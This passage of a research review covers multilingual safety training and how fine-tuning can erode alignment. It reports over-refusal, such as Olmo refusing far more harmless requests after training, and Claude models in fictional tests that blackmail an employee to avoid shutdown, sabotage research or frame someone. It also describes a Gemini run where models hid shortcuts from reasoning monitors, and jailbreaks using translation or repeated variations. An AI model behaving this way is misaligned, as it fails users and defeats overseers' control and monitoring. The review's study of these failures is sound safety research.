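Neuwinger and colleagues tried to cover many more languages without teaching models to refuse too much. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, is built from request templates with gaps for the terms that determine whether a request is harmful. Filling the gaps differently produces harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording. Some versions also use local organisations, groups or events. The training data cover 44 languages, and the main test covers 60.

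They first fine-tuned each model on refusals of the harmful requests and useful answers to the harmless ones, mixed with general instructions. They then added preference tuning. The table shows percentage results for four instruction-tuned models before training, after the first stage and after both stages. The last column shows scores on a test of grade-school maths.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
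|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Harmful answers became rare in all four models. Unnecessary refusals increased most in Olmo, which even after preference tuning refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before. Both versions of Apertus became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. All four models lost 7 to 16 points in maths, which may be partly due to the general instructions in the training mix rather than the safety data.

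Safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training data as in the 44 languages it included. The models therefore learned something more general than how to refuse in each language separately. However, with 44 training languages, most new languages will resemble at least one of them.

Safety training in a smaller set of languages transfers less dependably. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested it on ten languages. The effects of ordinary supervised fine-tuning varied among languages outside the training data. On one test, the share of unsafe answers fell from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian and from 9.5% to 2.5% in Thai, stayed at about 95% in Swahili, and rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. On a second test, the Javanese share fell slightly.

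Qin and colleagues propose using the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives the request in both English and the other language, reasons in English and answers in the other language. A second copy receives the request only in the other language, and training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's. They report better safety than with ordinary training, including in languages left out of the data. The method depends on the model already being able to give the right response when it is given the English version, much as a translation model can often write German when the source is English.

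### Wrong answers in Hausa

Refusal rates don't measure whether a model answers ordinary medical questions safely. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in West Africa. Five were small models that can run on local hardware, and the sixth was a frontier model accessed through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines on a scale from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one, with 0 for a wrong or missing answer.

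The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, so the questions can be answered well in Hausa, but the small models mostly failed to do so. Two of the small models had received extra medical training, but it gave them no advantage in Hausa.

The study includes only 128 responses, and some of the frontier model's answers are missing because of service errors. The second rater scored the small models slightly higher in Hausa, at 0.18, but found the same large difference from the frontier model. The raters agreed poorly on which answers were harmful, mainly because they judged unintelligible or evasive replies to emergencies differently. An estimated 38% or 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how the team counted those replies.

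Some of the answers were also in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. Oladimeji and colleagues suggest that some models don't separate African languages well enough to choose between them reliably. Native speakers who reviewed outputs for Oppong and colleagues noticed similar errors. Qwen 2.5 replied to Twi in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and to Amharic in Chinese or Japanese.

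### Which explanation fits each finding?

The multilingual refusal gap fits the surviving-prior explanation best, if the prior is the model's tendency to answer whatever a user asks. Safety training weakens that tendency in languages where it supplies enough examples, but the tendency persists in others. This explanation predicts that adding languages to the training will help, as it did with the templates and in the larger RefusEU model. It also predicts the high rate of harmful answers to English requests after training only on Latvian, but not Llama 3.3's better behaviour outside English. The tendency to answer comes partly from instruction tuning, not only from pretraining.

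The dispute over representation is about why the tendency survives. If a model represents the harm but doesn't act on it, the failure resembles the one in Llama 3 8B, which could write Chinese but rarely did until researchers switched off some neurons. If the representation is too weak, the model lacks part of the skill that refusal requires, and none of the three explanations is needed. The evidence from Gemma, Qwen and the three languages in Ivanova's study suggests both happen.

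Fine-tuning that generalises too far explains different errors. Olmo's unnecessary refusals fit this explanation because the model extended refusal to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The smaller RefusEU model's change of response language after English-only training also fits, although the copies trained on more languages had some trouble too. Detoxification spread from English to 17 languages through the same kind of generalisation, which in this case gave a result that developers want.

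There is little sign that English safety training made models less safe in other languages, the safety equivalent of the collapse in Llama 2's Korean answers. In RefusEU, English-only training reduced harmful answers in all 12 languages. The closest counterexample is the rise in harmful answers in Javanese, but it appeared on only one of two tests, and the training data included three languages besides English.

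These studies did not test for reward-driven drift. To detect it, researchers would have to track refusals in several languages while reinforcement learning rewards something that competes with refusing, such as helpfulness. These studies instead used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or changes to finished models.

The clinical errors in Hausa seem to come mainly from small models' limited ability. The answers in Swahili are harder to explain, because neither a bias towards English nor a rule learned from English examples predicts them. A model may fall back on whichever better-known language it represents most similarly to Hausa, but nobody has tested this.

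## What carries over to other safety behaviours, and what does not?

The case for learning about safety from wrong-language output is an argument from analogy:

1. A small amount of training after pretraining determines which language a chat model answers in, and also whether it refuses harmful requests and behaves honestly.
2. Both kinds of behaviour fail on inputs that this training didn't cover.
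3. Fixes and warnings from the language case should therefore apply to safety.

Training after pretraining probably matters more for safety than for language choice. The Llama base models usually stayed in the language of the prompt without any chat training, whereas refusal depends heavily on later training. Models refuse less often in languages with little text online, which supports the claim about coverage, although some of those failures to refuse may come from a poor command of the language.

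The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that failures which look alike have the same cause. This is false even among wrong-language failures. Training against false instructions got LLaMA to translate into French but mostly failed for Japanese, probably because the model had never learned to write Japanese well.

### Elasticity and the size of the datasets

If late training is so small, further training might easily undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that it does, and attribute this to the difference in size between the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. They call the tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance, which keeps a pretrained model close to its original behaviour, and rebound, which returns a fine-tuned model towards that behaviour when it is trained further on other data.

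In their argument, a language model is a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible responses and assume that a model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree. If the model learns several datasets, the share of responses that follow each branch is an average weighted by size:

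combined share = Σ (dataset size × share in that dataset) ÷ total size

They start with a large dataset for pretraining and a small one for alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people intend. Then they add an even smaller third dataset, which represents later fine-tuning, and calculate how much the compression of the first two changes:

change for alignment data ÷ change for pretraining data ≈ constant × (pretraining size ÷ alignment size)

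If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance changes the compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much as that of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both but stretches the softer one more.

The derivation's main weakness is that it treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together. A model learns them in order, and the most recent data has far more influence than its size suggests. Suppose pretraining includes a million responses to harmful requests, 5% of which are refusals, and a developer adds 1,000 examples that are all refusals. The combined share is only 5.1%, so under the derivation alignment training should barely work in the first place. That is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, whose behaviour changed a great deal after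 training on tens of thousands of prompts.

The derivation also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent and all follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. The independence assumption is doubtful too, because pretraining text also contains polite and careful answers.

The theorem also has a sign problem. It uses a normalised rate, defined as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues describe a lower value as better. If the definition is right, their result means that a little unrelated data makes the alignment data slightly easier to compress, which is the opposite of forgetting it. Compression of the smaller dataset still changes more, but the theorem doesn't establish that it gets worse.

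The argument therefore depends mostly on the experiments. To test for resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies of each after one third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward) and later copies on answers from earlier ones (backward). The table shows the forward and then the backward training loss for the first and last copies. A lower loss means the model fits the answers more easily.

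| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.2346 / 0.1666 | 0.2345 / 0.1835 | 0.2589 / 0.2341 |
| Truthful answers | 0.2542 / 0.2011 | 0.2429 / 0.1825 | 0.2898 / 0.2393 |
| Safe answers | 0.2883 / 0.2845 | 0.2606 / 0.2464 | 0.2709 / 0.2277 |

Going backward was easier in all 27 comparisons, including those with the middle copy, but for safe answers the gap was sometimes only about 1%. The result also has explanations that don't involve a pull towards pretraining. The late copy had already passed through the early copy's state, which could have made that state easier to return to. The early copy's answers may also have been more predictable.

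To test for rebound, the team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with better scores, but these fell faster and ended lower after training on the opposite kind. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Training on negative reviews first gave a similar pattern. These results are better evidence than the loss comparison, because a higher starting score doesn't explain a lower final one. However, the second stage deliberately taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning would do.

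In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested that with everyday instructions from Dolly. They measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example would change the model's weights, and trained separate copies of two chat models on examples with large and with middling gradients. For Llama 3.1 8B, the copy trained on large-gradient examples ended closer to the pretrained model (a divergence of 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the other copy), and its safety fell more. But the large-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, whereas chat models write at length, so some of the movement may reflect a change in format and have little to do with safety.

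If elasticity is real, its effects on language can be the opposite of its effects on safety. Pretraining gave mT5 the ability to write Russian, and the largest version kept more of that ability after English fine-tuning than the smallest, as we would expect from resistance. A tendency to return to pretrained behaviour might even help a Llama chat model answer Korean questions in Korean again, while making it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

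Further training doesn't always undo earlier fine-tuning. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek-reasoning model further with rewards for correct answers, it kept reasoning in Greek, although its pretraining presumably included far more English. A large imbalance in pretraining data is evidently not enough to make a model revert to its earlier behaviour if the new training does little to encourage that change.

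### Rebound one training step at a time

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound by what happens in a single step of supervised fine-tuning. They start with a score *S*, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a safe one. In a simplified version with one token position, and with no overlap between the tokens that lead to aligned and unaligned answers, the change in the score is proportional to:

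S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

drive = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ

Here *aᵢ* is the probability of token *i* in aligned answers, *bᵢ* is its probability in unaligned answers, and *pᵢ* is its frequency in the new training data. The driving force depends on whether the new data is more like the aligned or the unaligned answers. The rebound force depends only on the model's current behaviour and is stronger when that behaviour is narrow.

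Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and always starts its refusals with the same word, while its harmful answers start with one of ten equally likely words. The sum of squares is 1 for the refusals and 0.1 for the harmful answers, so the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals also started with one of ten equally likely words, the rebound would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Training on unrelated data, where the driving force is near zero, would therefore erode the refusals about 11 times as fast if they always started with the same word.

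"Force" is slightly misleading here. If the model trains on a representative sample of its own answers, the two terms cancel and nothing changes. The rebound is the part of an ordinary training step that lowers the probability of the model's current answers to make room for new ones. No term in the equation represents the pretraining data, so this account doesn't depend on comparing dataset sizes, as elasticity does.

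The researchers tested the predictions on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, after a short round of general instruction training. Models trained on safe answers and then on unsafe ones quickly returned to their starting level of safety, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. The researchers also built four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed template to a wide mix of styles, to test the effect of narrower training data. Models trained on the narrower sets were less safe after the first stage and lost their safety faster in the second, even when the second stage consisted only of ordinary instructions.

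In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on one behaviour, reversed it, and then trained them on the original behaviour again. They started the last stage from copies whose scores were close to the original baseline, so every model appeared to have lost what it had learned. Models with a longer first stage still relearned the behaviour faster, so the earlier training had left a trace that the scores didn't show. Elasticity, which describes a return to pretraining, doesn't account for this trace.

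Huang and colleagues didn't measure the forces because the quantities are too large to compute for real models. Their results fit the theory's predictions but don't confirm the mechanism. The theory also assumes that training on one example affects others in a roughly stable way, which may not hold in long training runs or in reinforcement learning.

All these experiments change the model's weights, so they provide no evidence about failures caused by distribution shift, which can occur even if a developer prevents all further training.

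### Training for situations that nobody listed

The closest safety equivalent is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's e-mail and learns that an employee is about to have the model shut down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

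Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the dilemmas required the model to act on its own and use software tools.

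This is the surviving-prior explanation applied to safety, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is expected if safety training had attached good behaviour partly to that name. Training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, before general chat training, also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that changing the prior changes the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from, since stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause.

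Models that chose blackmail often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was ethically doubtful, but recognising the problem wasn't enough to prevent the behaviour. Similarly, models answer some harmful requests in Swahili or Yoruba even though they internally represent those requests as harmful.

The team then compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

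| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15 |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | About 3 |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1 |

Showing the model the right action in nearly the same situation, without explaining it, had little effect. For language, examples of the right output were often sufficient, even when they made up only a small part of the training mix. This may be because a Korean answer to a Korean question leaves little doubt about what the model should learn, while an answer that doesn't involve blackmail fits many rules, including "don't do this in e-mail scenarios". Explaining why the action was chosen rules out some of these.

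The advice data worked as well as the test-like dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though in these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. It also carried over better to a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on audits it hadn't targeted. The last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely, mattered more than the form of the data. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data.

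What a model learns from fine-tuning also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before alignment training, trained them on documents about their intended values. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on those documents. English-only instruction tuning also affected models differently, with some still responding in the user's language and others switching to English.

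In a more recent and less encouraging assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

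### When a penalty hides the failure

Rewards and penalties can also change what a model reveals without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

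Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have overstated the improvement. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning are harder to detect than the stray English and Chinese words that got past M-Thinker's language check. A stricter detector could count those words, but an unmentioned shortcut may leave nothing in the reasoning to count, so someone has to examine the work itself.

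This problem may be getting worse. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### Differences that limit the comparison

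A language detector can select Korean answers using little compute, and it is nearly always right about a full sentence. Checking most other safety behaviours takes judgement, and the model used as a judge may share the faults of the model being trained. When Kutasov and colleagues used the scoring model from Anthropic's ordinary reinforcement learning to select good answers to the dilemmas, the results were even worse than with the 15% method. They believe that this scoring model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

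Some safety failures have usable tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests designed to get around safety training. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Researchers can therefore make progress on failures that people have already described and can measure, even without a perfect check. That lack matters more for failures that nobody has thought to test, and for benchmarks that a model could pass for the wrong reasons.

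Users can see when a model replies in the wrong language, so a low complaint rate would be decent evidence that it uses the right one. The same rate would be poor evidence of honesty, because research that a model has quietly sabotaged may look exactly like good work.

Few people have a reason to make a chat model answer in the wrong language, but some work hard to get past its refusals, and a low average failure rate gives less protection against people who keep trying. If a model refuses 99% of the variations on a harmful request and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance of at least one success. One way to vary the request is to translate it into a language with weak safety training. Reducing wrong-language output from 10% to 1% solves most of the problem for most users, but the same reduction in failed refusals may only slow a determined attacker.

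These differences mostly affect how much confidence a successful fix deserves. The warnings carry over more easily. If training fails to generalise when the right answer is obvious and easy to check, there is little reason to assume it will generalise when the answer is disputed.

### Practices that the evidence supports

Developers should vary the situations in safety training, including details that don't affect the right answer. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more complex background instructions to chats in which users made harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests during reinforcement learning. Developers should also vary the wording of refusals, because Huang and colleagues' models quickly lost refusals learned from a fixed template.

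Developers should pair examples of good behaviour with explanations and check that the effect lasts through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on the constitution and on high-quality answers persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They did not test reinforcement learning that rewards bad behaviour, and don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to exploit such rewards.

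Developers should keep some tests unlike anything in the training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to its blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Developers who had looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Tests of refusals should also cover languages that the safety training left out.

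Safety needs retesting after any further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, and the choice of examples can limit the damage. Bach and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after training on 3,000 everyday instructions:

| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
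| Middling gradients | 5.8 | 4.9 |

In a separate comparison, examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Choosing examples by gradient size requires no additional safety data, but even those with mid-sized gradients left both models less safe than before.

Good behaviour after a repair doesn't show that the earlier fault is gone. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful answers until they misbehaved broadly, then corrected them with a few training steps on harmless data. A few more steps on the harmful data brought the misbehaviour back. Developers who release a model's weights, or let customers fine-tune it, should therefore test how much further training would restore the fault.
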